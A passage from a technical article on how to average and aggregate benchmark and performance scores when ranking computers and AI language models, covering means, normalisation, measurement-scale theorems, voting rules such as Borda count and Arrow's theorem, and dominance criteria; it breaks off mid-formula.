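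This is consistent with the theorem, which restricts rules only when the inputs have independent units. Times in seconds share a unit, so comparisons of sums and of geometric means are both meaningful, and scale type doesn't determine which to use. If two jobs run side by side instead of one after the other, the sum is the wrong measure, because the user waits only for the longer one.

The arithmetic mean can rank computers wrongly when it is applied to rates instead of times. In another of Smith's examples, two programs each perform 100 million operations. Computer 1 runs them in 1 and 1,000 seconds, so its rates are 100 and 0.1 million operations per second, which average about 50. Computer 3 takes 20 seconds for each, so its average rate is 5. The arithmetic mean makes Computer 1 look ten times as fast, although it takes 25 times as long to finish both programs. The *harmonic mean*, which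 is *n* divided by the sum of the reciprocals, is 0.2 for Computer 1 and 5 for Computer 3. When every program does the same amount of work, the harmonic mean of the rates equals total operations divided by total time.

John, in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, gives a rule for averaging any metric of the form *A*/*B*. The harmonic mean is right if every benchmark has the same *A*, and the arithmetic mean is right if every benchmark has the same *B*. Smith's conclusion that nobody should use the arithmetic mean for rates therefore goes too far.

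Suppose a language model writes 100 tokens per second in short chats and 20 per second with long documents. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word.) If it writes 1,000 tokens for each task, the chats take 10 seconds and the documents take 50, so its overall speed is 2,000/60, or about 33 tokens per second, which is the harmonic mean of the two speeds. If it instead spends a minute on each task, it writes 7,200 tokens in 120 seconds, so its overall speed is 60 tokens per second, which is the arithmetic mean.

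John considers the geometric mean appropriate for quantities that multiply, such as the gains from successive stages of an amplifier. Similarly, if new chips double a model's speed and new software then multiplies it by eight, the model runs 16 times as fast. The geometric mean of the two gains is 4, since two fourfold gains would have the same overall effect.

### Known workloads and samples of programs

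Mashey reconciles the two sides by separating cases where the workload is known from cases where it isn't. Iqbal and John (2010) explain this distinction in *Confusion by All Means*. Some users know which programs they will run and how often, so they have an algebra problem that a weighted arithmetic or harmonic mean solves, as Smith and John argue. But a published benchmark has to serve buyers whose workloads nobody knows. Its programs are then a sample from a larger population, and the benchmarker has to estimate how much faster one machine tends to be than another across that population.

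When comparing two machines' speeds, there is good reason to average the logarithms of their speed ratios. If A is twice as fast as B, then B is half as fast as A, and neither machine is the natural reference. The logarithms of 2 and 1/2 are equal and opposite, so averaging them treats the two directions alike. Converting the average back from logarithms gives the geometric mean of the ratios.

If the logarithms of the ratios are normally distributed, the ratios have a *lognormal* distribution, and their geometric mean estimates the median ratio. A randomly chosen program is equally likely to have a ratio above or below this median. The median is useful to a buyer, but it does not predict how long any set of jobs will take.

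SPEC makes a related argument for the geometric mean in its graphics tests. If a system draws 1 frame per second on the first test and 100 on the second, a 10% improvement on the first raises its arithmetic mean by only 0.1%, from 50.5 to 50.55, while a 10% improvement on the second raises it by about 10%, to 55.5. The geometric mean rises by about 5% in both cases. The geometric mean therefore suits a buyer who cares equally about proportional gains on both tests, but someone with a known set of scenes to draw would still do better to add up the times.

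Iqbal and John tested the lognormal assumption on SPEC's published results for its 2006 benchmark. Of 2,125 machines tested on the 12 programs that mainly use whole-number arithmetic, only 526 had speed ratios that passed as lognormal on the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for bell curves. Only 362 passed as normal without taking logarithms. Most of the failures were caused by one program, a quantum mechanics simulation that is easy to split between processors, which manufacturers had tuned their compilers to exploit. Without that program, more than 97% of the machines passed, although a test on so few programs can easily miss a departure from the bell curve.

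A single program like this can noticeably inflate a geometric mean. If 11 programs run 30 times as fast as on the reference machine and the twelfth runs 600 times as fast, the geometric mean is 38.5, which is 28% higher than if all 12 ran 30 times as fast. Iqbal and John recommend reporting how widely the ratios vary and treating outliers separately. SPEC publishes every program's result, so readers can do this themselves. Mashey explained in newsgroup posts from 1995 and 1996 that SPEC had always insisted on this because no one could be sure how much of a given user's workload each program represented.

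### Costs of AI systems

The same distinction applies to an AI bill. Suppose Model P costs $0.01 for each email it answers and $20 for each piece of old software it rewrites, while Model Q costs $0.04 and $10. An office with 1,000 emails and 10 rewrites a month would pay $210 for P and $140 for Q. With 10,000 emails and 10 rewrites, it would pay $300 for P and $500 for Q. The geometric mean of the two prices is lower for P ($0.45) than for Q ($0.63), even though Q is cheaper for the first workload. The bills are equal at about 333 emails per rewrite, so an office that roughly knows its mix can choose the cheaper model without any average.

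John's rule also applies to the cost per solved task. Suppose a model solves nine easy tasks for $9 in total and one hard task for $30. Its cost per solved task is $1 on the easy set and $30 on the hard set. The plain average of these is $15.50, but the model solved ten tasks for $39, or $3.90 each. The plain average would be right only if the model had solved the same number of tasks in each set.

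Adding up tokens instead of dollars can mislead, just as adding up grams of different pollutants can. Different models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and developers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. Multiplying the number of each kind of token by its price and adding the results gives the total cost, which is what a buyer needs.

### Scores relative to human performance

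Some researchers want to apply SPEC's method to measures of quality. Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, build on a talk in which Mashey criticised the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, an older set of eight language tasks. SuperGLUE averages accuracy with other metrics, such as F1, which combines the share of a system's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The language model ERNIE 3.0 had a higher arithmetic mean than people, although people did better on four of the eight tasks. Mashey found that people came out ahead when one outlying task was removed.

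Church and Alonso propose dividing each score by the human score on the same task and taking the geometric mean, so that a result above 1 would mean better than human. This removes the units, but the problem Mashey found remains, because the geometric mean is above 1 with the outlier and below 1 without it.

Dividing by human scores doesn't change the models' ranking either. The geometric mean of the ratios is the model's geometric mean divided by the human one, so the human scores cancel when we compare two models. This helps if the human scores are unreliable, but it also means that the ranking makes sense only if geometric means of the original scores do.

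For accuracy, they usually don't. Suppose Model A gets 90% and 50% on two benchmarks, and Model B gets 70% on both.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | tie |
| Arithmetic mean of error rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | tie |
| Geometric mean of accuracy | 0.67 | 0.70 | B |
| Geometric mean of error rate | 0.22 | 0.30 | A |

Accuracy and error rate contain the same information, since each is 1 minus the other, but the geometric mean can reverse the ranking when we switch between them. The product-form theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only changes of unit, which multiply each score by a constant, and *x* → 1 − *x* does not. The arithmetic mean gives the same ranking either way, because the average error rate is always 1 minus the average accuracy.

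The ranking reverses because ratios of error rates differ from ratios of accuracies. On the first benchmark, A's accuracy is only 1.29 times B's, but B makes three times as many errors as A. Comparing the models with human scores doesn't remove the reversal. If people get 80% on both benchmarks, A's geometric mean accuracy is 0.84 times the human level and B's is 0.88 times, so B looks closer to human. For error rates, A's geometric mean is 1.12 times the human level and B's is 1.5 times, so A looks closer.

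A model that scores 0 on one benchmark has a geometric mean of 0, however well it does on the others. Church and Alonso mention that researchers in information retrieval have avoided this by adding a small number to every score, but the choice of number can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose one model scores 0 and 0.9 on two benchmarks, and another scores 0.1 on both. If we add 0.01 to every score, the second model has the higher geometric mean (0.11 against 0.095). If we add 0.02, the first model does (0.136 against 0.12).

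Multiplying accuracies makes sense when the product is the probability of completing a job. Suppose a job consists of one task from each benchmark, and success on one is independent of success on the other. If the model must succeed at both, A completes 45% of jobs and B completes 49%, so B is better, as the geometric mean of accuracy implies. If one success is enough, a model fails the job only when it fails both tasks. This happens 5% of the time for A and 9% for B, so A is better, as the geometric mean of error implies.

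## Averaging across benchmarks with independent scales

Most leaderboards combine benchmarks whose scores have no common unit. Evaluators often normalise the scores before averaging them, for instance by rescaling each benchmark to run from 0 to 1. This removes the original units, but it can also change which model has the highest average.

In the invented scores below, Model A has the higher raw mean. All the models tested score between 50 and 100 on the first benchmark and between 30 and 50 on the second. If we rescale both ranges to run from 0 to 1, Model B has the higher mean.

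| Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Mean | First, rescaled | Second, rescaled | Mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| B | 70 | 48 | 59 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

### Normalising is weighting

The usual normalisations subtract a reference score *c* and divide by a spread *d*. If Model A has scores *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and Model B has scores *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, the difference between their normalised means is

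(1/*n*) Σ [(*xᵢ* − *cᵢ*)/*dᵢ* − (*yᵢ* − *cᵢ*)/*dᵢ*] = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)/*dᵢ*.

The reference scores cancel, and each benchmark has a weight of 1/*dᵢ*. In the example, *d* is 50 for the first benchmark and 20 for the second, so a point on the second counts as much as 2.5 points on the first. Model A is 10 points ahead on the first benchmark and 8 points behind on the second, so B wins whenever a point on the second counts for more than 1.25 points on the first.

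Averaging raw scores is also a choice of weights, because it treats a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on the other. A percentage is already a normalised score, since it is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with between 100 and 30,000 questions each. Averaging the percentages from the smallest and largest would make one question in the small benchmark count as much as 300 in the large one.

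Normalisation methods differ mainly in where *c* and *d* come from:

| Method | *c* | *d* | Do other models affect the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max over the models tested | lowest score | highest score minus lowest | yes |
| Min–max over possible scores | lowest possible score | highest possible score minus lowest | no |
| Z-score | mean of all models | standard deviation of all models | yes |
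| Chance correction | score expected from guessing | perfect score minus *c* | no |

Suppose A and B are the only models tested. Under the first method, the better model on each benchmark gets 1 and the other gets 0, so A and B tie at 0.5 however large their leads are. Z-scores give a tie as well. The winner then depends on which third model joins them:

| Scores of Model C | Min–max means of A and B | Z-score means of A and B | Winner |
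|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 44 | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.00 and 0.61 | B |
| 75 and 30 | 0.78 and 0.50 | 0.66 and −0.02 | A |

Model C comes last in both cases, and the scores of A and B do not change. C affects the result only by widening the score range on one benchmark or the other, which reduces that benchmark's weight.

Z-scores give the most weight to benchmarks on which the models barely differ. If the standard deviation is 1 point on a nearly solved benchmark and 15 points on a hard one, a 1-point lead on the first counts as much as a 15-point lead on the second. This could be reasonable if the last few points are the hardest to gain. But the remaining differences might also come from mistakes in the answer key, and the standard deviation can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

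Chance correction has a clearer rationale. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random, with probability *g* of guessing right. Its expected score is *x* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which gives

*k* = (*x* − *g*)/(1 − *g*).

With four options, *g* is 1/4, and the correction multiplies every gap between models by 4/3. This changes the winner in the example if the first benchmark has open-ended questions and the second is multiple choice with four options. On the second benchmark, A's score of 40 becomes 20 and B's score of 48 becomes 30.7, which gives B the higher mean, 50.3 against 50.

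The correction depends on how models guess. A model that always rules out two wrong options and guesses between the other two scores 50%, which under the formula means it knows a third of the answers.

Evaluators who prefer min–max scaling or z-scores can stop new entries from reordering old ones by computing *c* and *d* once, from a fixed set of reference models, and publishing the values. The weights will still depend on which models are in that set.

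### A common unit but no common zero

For a comparison of means to be meaningful, the benchmarks need a common unit, but they don't need a common zero. Suppose each benchmark may undergo the transformation *x* → *ax* + *bᵢ*, where *a* is positive and the same for every benchmark while *bᵢ* can differ. The difference between two models' means becomes

(1/*n*) Σ [(*axᵢ* + *bᵢ*) − (*ayᵢ* + *bᵢ*)] = *a* · (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*).

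This has the same sign as before, so the same model wins.

When benchmarks have no common unit, some pair of possible results will always change order by mean score when the benchmarks are rescaled. Suppose an admissible transformation multiplies one benchmark's scores by *a*₁ and another's by a larger number *a*₂. Suppose also that model A leads model B by *d*₁ on the first benchmark, B leads A by *d*₂ on the second, and they tie on all the others. If *d*₂ is smaller than *d*₁ but larger than (*a*₁/*a*₂)*d*₁, then A has the higher mean before the transformation, because *d*₁ > *d*₂, and B has the higher mean after it, because *a*₂*d*₂ > *a*₁*d*₁.

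Timing races works the same way. Two people run the same two races, and the officials start the clock late in each race, by different amounts. Each runner's total time comes out too low, but the difference between the totals is right, because each late start shortens both runners' readings equally. If the clock showed minutes in one race and seconds in the other, the difference between the sums of the readings would be wrong too.

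The argument fails if one runner skipped a race. Similarly, the *bᵢ* cancel only when both models were tested on the same benchmarks, which is seldom the case with public scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* compiles scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible scores exist, even though the dataset leaves out models and benchmarks with few results. If each model's average covers only the benchmarks it was tested on, a model can get a higher average simply by skipping the ones where all models score low.

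Aczél, Roberts and Rosenbaum also worked out which rules for combining scores suit benchmarks with a common unit and independent zeros. If the combined score is to be on an interval scale, it must be a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. If the rule must also treat all benchmarks alike, and return the common value when all the scores are equal, it must be the arithmetic mean.

Many more rules are meaningful when all benchmarks share a single interval scale, and *Aggregation functions for decision making* shows that these include the minimum and maximum. Neither is meaningful when each benchmark has its own zero, because finding a model's lowest or highest score requires comparing its level on one benchmark with its level on another. The mean requires only that score differences be comparable across benchmarks.

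### Rules that depend on one benchmark

On independent ratio scales, the geometric mean makes it unnecessary to agree on a common unit. No comparable formula exists for independent ordinal scales. Marichal and Mesiar report a theorem, which they credit to Kim (1990), about continuous functions *F* that combine a model's scores on *n* benchmarks. If each benchmark may undergo its own strictly increasing transformation, comparisons between combined scores are meaningful only if

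*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *g*(*xₖ*)

for one fixed benchmark *k*, where *g* is continuous and either strictly monotonic or constant. The combined score therefore depends on one benchmark at most. A rule that treats several benchmarks alike cannot pick one out, so it has to give every model the same score.

Suppose a rule combines scores from two benchmarks so that raising either score always raises the combined score. There are many cases in which model A leads on the first benchmark and model B leads on the second. Rescaling can turn any of these cases into any other, so they must all have the same outcome.

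- They can't all be ties. If they were, scores of (1, 0) and (2, 0) would both tie with (0, 1), although raising the first score from 1 to 2 should have helped.
- If the leader on the first benchmark always wins, (*ε*, 0) beats (0, 1) for every positive *ε*, however small. As *ε* shrinks to zero, continuity implies that (0, 0) is at least as good as (0, 1), although raising the second score from 0 to 1 should have helped.
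- If the leader on the second benchmark always wins, the same argument applies with the benchmarks swapped.

So no continuous rule can reward improvement on both benchmarks and remain meaningful.

Dropping the continuity requirement helps very little. A leaderboard could rank models on the first benchmark and use the second only to break ties, and no rescaling would change this ranking. But when scores can take any value in an interval, assigning each model a single number cannot reproduce such a ranking. Marichal and Mesiar find that the theorem still holds without continuity when the scores range over an open interval, except that *g* may have jumps.

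Scales with fixed end points allow a small exception. If 0% and 100% keep their meaning under every transformation, the number of benchmarks on which a model scores 100% is meaningful. However, ranking models by this number is not continuous, and it cannot distinguish between models with no perfect scores.

When scores can take any real value, independent interval scales allow exactly the same rules as independent ordinal scales, even though interval scales carry information about gaps. A comparison of two models involves only two scores from each benchmark, and a transformation of the form *x* → *ax* + *b* can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying by 0.0025 and adding 59.9 turns 80 and 40 into 60.1 and 60, so a 40-point lead must count the same as a 0.1-point lead.

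Rescaling an interval scale doesn't change the ratio between two gaps, but a ratio of gaps involves at least three scores. Min–max scaling over the models tested and z-scores take the extra scores from other models. Their rankings stay the same when someone rescales a benchmark, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but only because a model's combined score also depends on other models' results. Chance correction instead takes its reference points from the benchmark, and it gives a common unit only if going from guessing to a perfect score is worth the same on every benchmark.

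### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Economists reached a similar conclusion about voting. *Social choice theory* studies how to combine many people's preferences into one, and its best-known result is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate it for evaluation, with models in place of candidates and metrics in place of voters. Benchmarks can take the place of voters as well. With at least three models and two benchmarks, no rule for turning the benchmarks' rankings into an overall ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

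- it works for every possible combination of rankings;
- it always produces a complete ranking without cycles;
- if every benchmark puts A above B, the overall ranking does too;
- the overall order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders those two models (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*);
- no benchmark is a *dictator*, meaning one whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows.

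Ranking by one benchmark and breaking ties with another satisfies the first four conditions but fails the fifth. The combined scores permitted by Marichal and Mesiar's theorem also rank models by a single benchmark, in either the same or the reverse order, unless they are constant.

Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, which leave out strength of preference. *Cardinal* utilities include it, because they lie on an interval scale. Amartya Sen proved in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that cardinal utilities don't avoid the impossibility if one person's utilities can't be compared with another's, which means that each person's utilities lie on an independent interval scale.

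Sen's result follows from the point about 80 and 40. Suppose the overall order of A and B must depend only on their own scores and must not change when each benchmark is rescaled separately. Rescaling can change a lead to any size, so the order can depend only on which model leads on each benchmark. Each benchmark then contributes only a ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies.

A common unit removes the obstacle because the arithmetic mean then produces a complete ranking without cycles and compares two models using only their own scores. It also ranks one model above another whenever the first scores higher on every benchmark, and no single benchmark always determines the ranking. However, using a common unit requires everyone to accept that a point on one benchmark is worth a stated number of points on another.

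### Ranks and win rates

Evaluators who don't want to choose a unit often average ranks instead. In the *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, a model earns one point on each benchmark for every model it beats. *Mean win rate* is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over benchmarks. When there are no ties, a model's mean win rate is its Borda total divided by a constant, so Borda count, mean win rate and average rank all put the models in the same order.

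These rankings don't change when someone applies a different increasing transformation to each benchmark's scores, which is their great advantage. Arrow's theorem implies that they must have some other defect. In an invented example that shows this defect, three benchmarks rank the models A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Model | Points from the first three | Points from the other two | Total | Mean win rate | Total without C |
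|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.7 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | – |

Model B wins on points. If we remove C, which B beats on every benchmark, A wins by three benchmarks to two.

The order changes because C lies between B and A on two of the benchmarks. B's lead over A counts as two steps on each of those, while A's lead over B counts as one step on each of the other three. Rank points measure each lead by the number of other models that fall between the two being compared. A developer could exploit this by entering near-copies of a model. With three copies of C instead of one, B's lead grows from one point to five (17 to 12).

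Ranks also discard the size of each lead, which is wasteful if the scores convey more than order.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for such reversals in HELM, a large evaluation suite that includes MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Within each subject, they combined rankings of the models from different metrics (accuracy, response time and output length) rather than from different benchmarks. On high-school world history, they started with 15 models and then added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. The Llama 2 model was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it moved Claude down a place on response time without moving GPT-3.5. Adding a model caused such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

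Leaderboards still use these rules despite the reversals. Gordienko and colleagues describe mean win rate as widely used and note that MTEB uses the Borda count. MTEB is a leaderboard for models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks.

### Majorities and cycles

*Pairwise majority* places A above B if A beats B on more benchmarks than B beats A, so their order doesn't depend on the other models in the table. In the example with five benchmarks, A beats both B and C on three, and B beats C on all five, which gives the order A, B, C.

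But majorities can go round in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues found this example in the MMLU subject of formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Length in bytes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A search through sets of three models and three metrics found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

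Machine-learning researchers have tried several voting rules. In 2022, Colombo and colleagues proposed aiming for the *Kemeny consensus*, the ranking that disagrees with the benchmarks' rankings on the fewest pairs of models. *Metritocracy* (2025), which uses voting theory to choose smaller sets of metrics, notes that Colombo and colleagues approximated this ranking with the Borda count. The approximation can pick a different winner. In the example with five benchmarks, the order A, B, C has four disagreements and the order B, A, C has five, so the Kemeny consensus puts A first, while the Borda count puts B first.

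In 2023, Rofin and colleagues introduced Vote'n'Rank, a set of eight voting procedures for benchmarks. They said the usual averaging of scores rests on "unspoken utilitarian principles", since utilitarians also add up gains and losses across people. In 2024, Zhang and Hardt used Arrow's theorem to describe a trade-off between diversity and stability. Benchmarks that rank models very differently cover more abilities, but they also make the overall order more sensitive to irrelevant models.

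Gordienko and colleagues reply that Arrow's first condition is too demanding for evaluation, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. They describe three patterns that guarantee a majority ranking without cycles. The best known is *single-peakedness*, which means the models can be put in one order such that performance on each metric peaks at one model and falls in both directions from there. For this pattern, the guarantee requires an odd number of metrics.

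For the MMLU subject of human aging, one version of GPT-4, which is the most accurate, is at one end of the line, and GPT-3.5, which is the fastest, is at the other. Between them is another version of GPT-4, which gives the shortest answers. This middle model beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

In tests of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on the 57 subjects, pairwise majority gave a ranking without cycles in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The success rate depends heavily on what the metrics measure. Cycles never occurred with three measures of accuracy, but they occurred in about 19% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Majority voting is therefore most reliable when the metrics nearly agree and the choice of how to combine them matters least.

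When cycles occur, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other. If none exists, they recommend reporting a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, 40 had a complete majority ranking, another 21 had a model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 allowed a shortlist.

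### How often the choice changes the result

If every benchmark score depended only on a single underlying ability and rose with it, all weights and voting rules would give the same ranking. Real scores come fairly close to this. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, two factors account for more than 90% of the variation between models on the largest sets of benchmarks that have scores for all the same models. The choice of weights is therefore unlikely to rank a very weak model above a very strong one.

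But leaderboard users usually care about models near the top, where a small share of the variation can decide the order. Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that one factor explained 95.25% of the variation in scores. Yet for two pairs of tasks with very similar content, the Kendall correlations between the model rankings were only 0.29 and 0.24. If there are no ties, the two tasks in each pair put more than a third of all pairs of models in opposite orders.

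The disagreement came largely from scoring conventions. One task in a pair might give partial credit where the other marked answers as right or wrong, and the tasks differed in whether they accepted alternative names for the same thing. The two tasks therefore don't share a scale, even though both report percentages.

A comparison is more convincing when several aggregation methods give the same result. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, aggregated their results both by score and by rank. Either way, EngGPT2 did better than the four other Italian models and worse than GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B. Weighting the benchmarks differently might still have changed these results.

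The choice of rule also affects how easily a developer can cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures a leaderboard's robustness by the smallest number of datasets on which a developer would have to train a model to reach first place. It derives this number for the mean, the median, mean win rate and pairwise majority, and calculates it for two real leaderboards (22 models on 57 subjects, and 4,507 models on 24 tasks). For rules that use only rankings, it proves that the developer's problem is identical to a known problem about bribing voters, in which a bribe to move a candidate up a voter's list costs the same however far the candidate moves.

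The mean can be vulnerable to an inflated score on a single benchmark. Suppose ten benchmarks count equally, and all models score about 20% on one of them. A developer who trains a model on the answers to that benchmark could raise its score there to 100% and its average by 8 points. If the best models' averages are within 3 points of each other, that gain would put any of them first. Under mean win rate, a model that ranks second on that benchmark can gain only one place there, no matter how much its score rises.

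### Choosing weights openly

These theorems concern rules that must work without any information about what a point on each benchmark is worth, so none of them shows that weighted averages are arbitrary. Someone with a particular use in mind often has that information.

Suppose a company wants a model for two kinds of work and estimates that each extra point on the first benchmark would save it $300 a month, and each extra point on the second $500. Model A's 10-point lead on the first is worth $3,000 a month and model B's 8-point lead on the second is worth $4,000, so the company should choose B. Rescaling a benchmark changes the dollar value of a point to match, so the conclusion stays the same. The statement "B is worth $1,000 a month more to this company" is therefore meaningful, although it may be false if the estimates are poor.

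This calculation assumes that a one-point gain on a benchmark is worth the same at any score. If the company can use a model only when it scores at least 75% on the first benchmark, going from 70% to 80% is worth far more than going from 50% to 60%. The company would then have to convert each score into dollars with a nonlinear function before adding. It would also have to check that success at one kind of work doesn't change the value of the other.

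Weights are harder to interpret when people state them as general importance. Suppose an evaluator decides that the first benchmark is 1.5 times as important as the second. These weights put A ahead by 64 to 61.2 on the raw scores, but they put B ahead by 0.60 to 0.56 on the scores rescaled from the ranges 50–100 and 30–50. The evaluator's statement doesn't determine which model ranks higher here until someone specifies what size of improvement on the first benchmark is worth 1.5 times what size of improvement on the second.

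Equal weights also need a justification, because they depend on how someone divided the subject. Sassella and colleagues chose nine datasets, of which three test mathematics and one tests programming. Weighting all nine equally would give mathematics three times the weight of programming, whereas weighting their seven categories equally would give the two the same weight. Either could be right for some purpose.

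Some weights express values more than predictions. For example, how much accuracy to give up for faster answers depends on what users want, and reasonable users may differ. An evaluator can state the trade-off they chose and let readers disagree with it, but can't settle the question by normalising the scores.

Even when the weights are disclosed, a developer who has seen the results can choose weights that put its own model first and justify them afterward. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing the weights before they run the tests, and by publishing every benchmark's score so that others can apply their own weights. When comparing two models on two benchmarks, they can also report the relative weight at which the winner changes. Here, A ranks first if a reader values a point on the second benchmark at less than 1.25 points on the first, and B ranks first if the reader values it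 at more.

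## Model rankings that hold under every admissible transformation

We can compare some models without agreeing on how many points on one benchmark equal a point on another, because the same model comes out ahead whatever number we choose. The number of such comparisons depends on the type of scale the scores are on. Here are invented scores for four models.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Mean |
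|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60.0 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 45 | 56.7 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 35 | 48.3 |
| D | 55 | 78 | 38 | 57.0 |

If all twelve scores lie on one shared interval scale, the means rank the models A, D, B, C in any unit, so the order of all six pairs is determined. If the scores carry less information, the order of some pairs is no longer determined.

### Better on every benchmark

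Suppose that each benchmark has its own ordinal scale. Let *xᵢ* be A's score on benchmark *i* and *yᵢ* be B's. A beats B under every admissible transformation if

φ₁(*x*₁) + … + φₙ(*x*ₙ) > φ₁(*y*₁) + … + φₙ(*y*ₙ)

for all strictly increasing φ₁, …, φₙ. This is true exactly when A scores at least as high as B on every benchmark and higher on at least one, a condition known as *Pareto dominance*.

If A scores at least as high as B on every benchmark and higher on at least one, the same is true of their transformed scores, so A always ranks higher. If A scores lower on some benchmark *j*, we can choose a φⱼ that stretches B's lead there until it outweighs all of A's leads elsewhere, and B ranks higher. If the models' scores are equal on every benchmark, they always tie.

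In the table, only the rankings of A over C and B over C hold under every admissible transformation. A has a higher mean than D, for example, but doubling the scores on benchmark 2 increases D's lead there from 18 points to 36. That is more than A's leads of 25 and 2 points combined, so D then has the higher mean.

If each of two models beats the other on some benchmark, changing one benchmark's unit can reverse which model has the higher average. Independent interval scales therefore settle no more pairs of models than independent ordinal scales do. A model that dominates another, scoring at least as high on every benchmark and higher on at least one, has the higher weighted average under every set of positive weights.

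Pareto dominance can't produce cycles, as majority voting can, and adding a third model can't change how it ranks the other two, as can happen with the Borda count. But it leaves some pairs unranked, so it gives only a *partial order*. The number of unranked pairs rises with the number of benchmarks. If two models were equally likely to lead on each of ten benchmarks, independently, one would dominate the other only about 0.2% of the time. Real scores are strongly correlated, so dominance is more common than that, but a single conflicting result rules it out.

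### Comparing sorted scores

If the benchmarks share one ordinal scale, the same transformation φ applies to every score, so fewer reversals are possible. A then beats B under every admissible transformation exactly when A has *first-order stochastic dominance* over B, meaning that the share of A's scores at or above *t* is at least as large as B's for every threshold *t*, and larger for some *t*.

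To prove it, list all the different scores of both models in increasing order as *v*₀, *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ. Let *gₖ* = φ(*vₖ*) − φ(*vₖ*₋₁) be the size of step *k* after the transformation, and let *dₖ* be the share of A's scores at or above *vₖ* minus the share of B's. Each transformed score is φ(*v*₀) plus all the steps up to that score, so A's transformed mean exceeds B's by

*g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + … + *g*ₘ*d*ₘ.

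An increasing transformation can give the steps any positive sizes, so the sum is always positive if no *dₖ* is negative and at least one is positive. If some *dₖ* is negative, making that step large enough makes the sum negative.

When models A and B have the same number of scores, we can check for dominance by sorting each model's scores from highest to lowest. A dominates B if each of A's scores is at least as high as B's score in the same position, and at least one is higher.

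| Model | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 78 | 55 | 38 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 35 |

A now dominates D as well as C, and B and D both dominate C. The other two pairs, A with B and B with D, remain unsettled. Subtracting 20 from every score of 40 or below keeps the scores in the same order and gives means of 53.3 for A, 56.7 for B, 41.7 for C and 50.3 for D. This puts B ahead of both A and D, while the four settled pairs keep their order.

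The diagrams below show all three orders. A model beats every model that can be reached from it by going down along the lines.

```
Shared interval     Shared ordinal     Independent ordinal

       A                A                  A     B     D
       |                |                   \   /
       D                D     B               C
       |                 \   /
       B                   C
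       |
       C
```

Sorting ignores which benchmark each score came from, so it compares A's 80 on benchmark 1 with D's 78 on benchmark 2. This is why A beats D even though D is 18 points ahead on benchmark 2. Anyone who uses this result has to accept that 80 on benchmark 1 is a better performance than 78 on benchmark 2, and that the benchmarks count equally.

### Mixing ordinal and cardinal metrics

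Evaluators often combine a metric they treat as cardinal, such as accuracy, with an ordinal one, such as a speed rating of slow, medium or fast. Treating both as ordinal would discard information about the size of differences in accuracy.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) proposes a criterion that uses both kinds of information for comparing classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. *Generalised stochastic dominance*, or GSD, considers every utility function *u* that turns a combination of scores into one number and follows two rules:

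- a combination that is better on some metric and no worse on any other gets a higher utility;
- an improvement counts at least as much as another if it is at least as large on every cardinal metric and, on every ordinal metric, starts no higher and ends no lower.

One classifier dominates another if its expected utility over the datasets is at least as high for every such *u*.

With accuracy and a speed rating as the only metrics, this has a simple meaning. If every combination of the two could occur, the rules would force *u* to have the form

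*u* = *β* × accuracy + *h*(speed),

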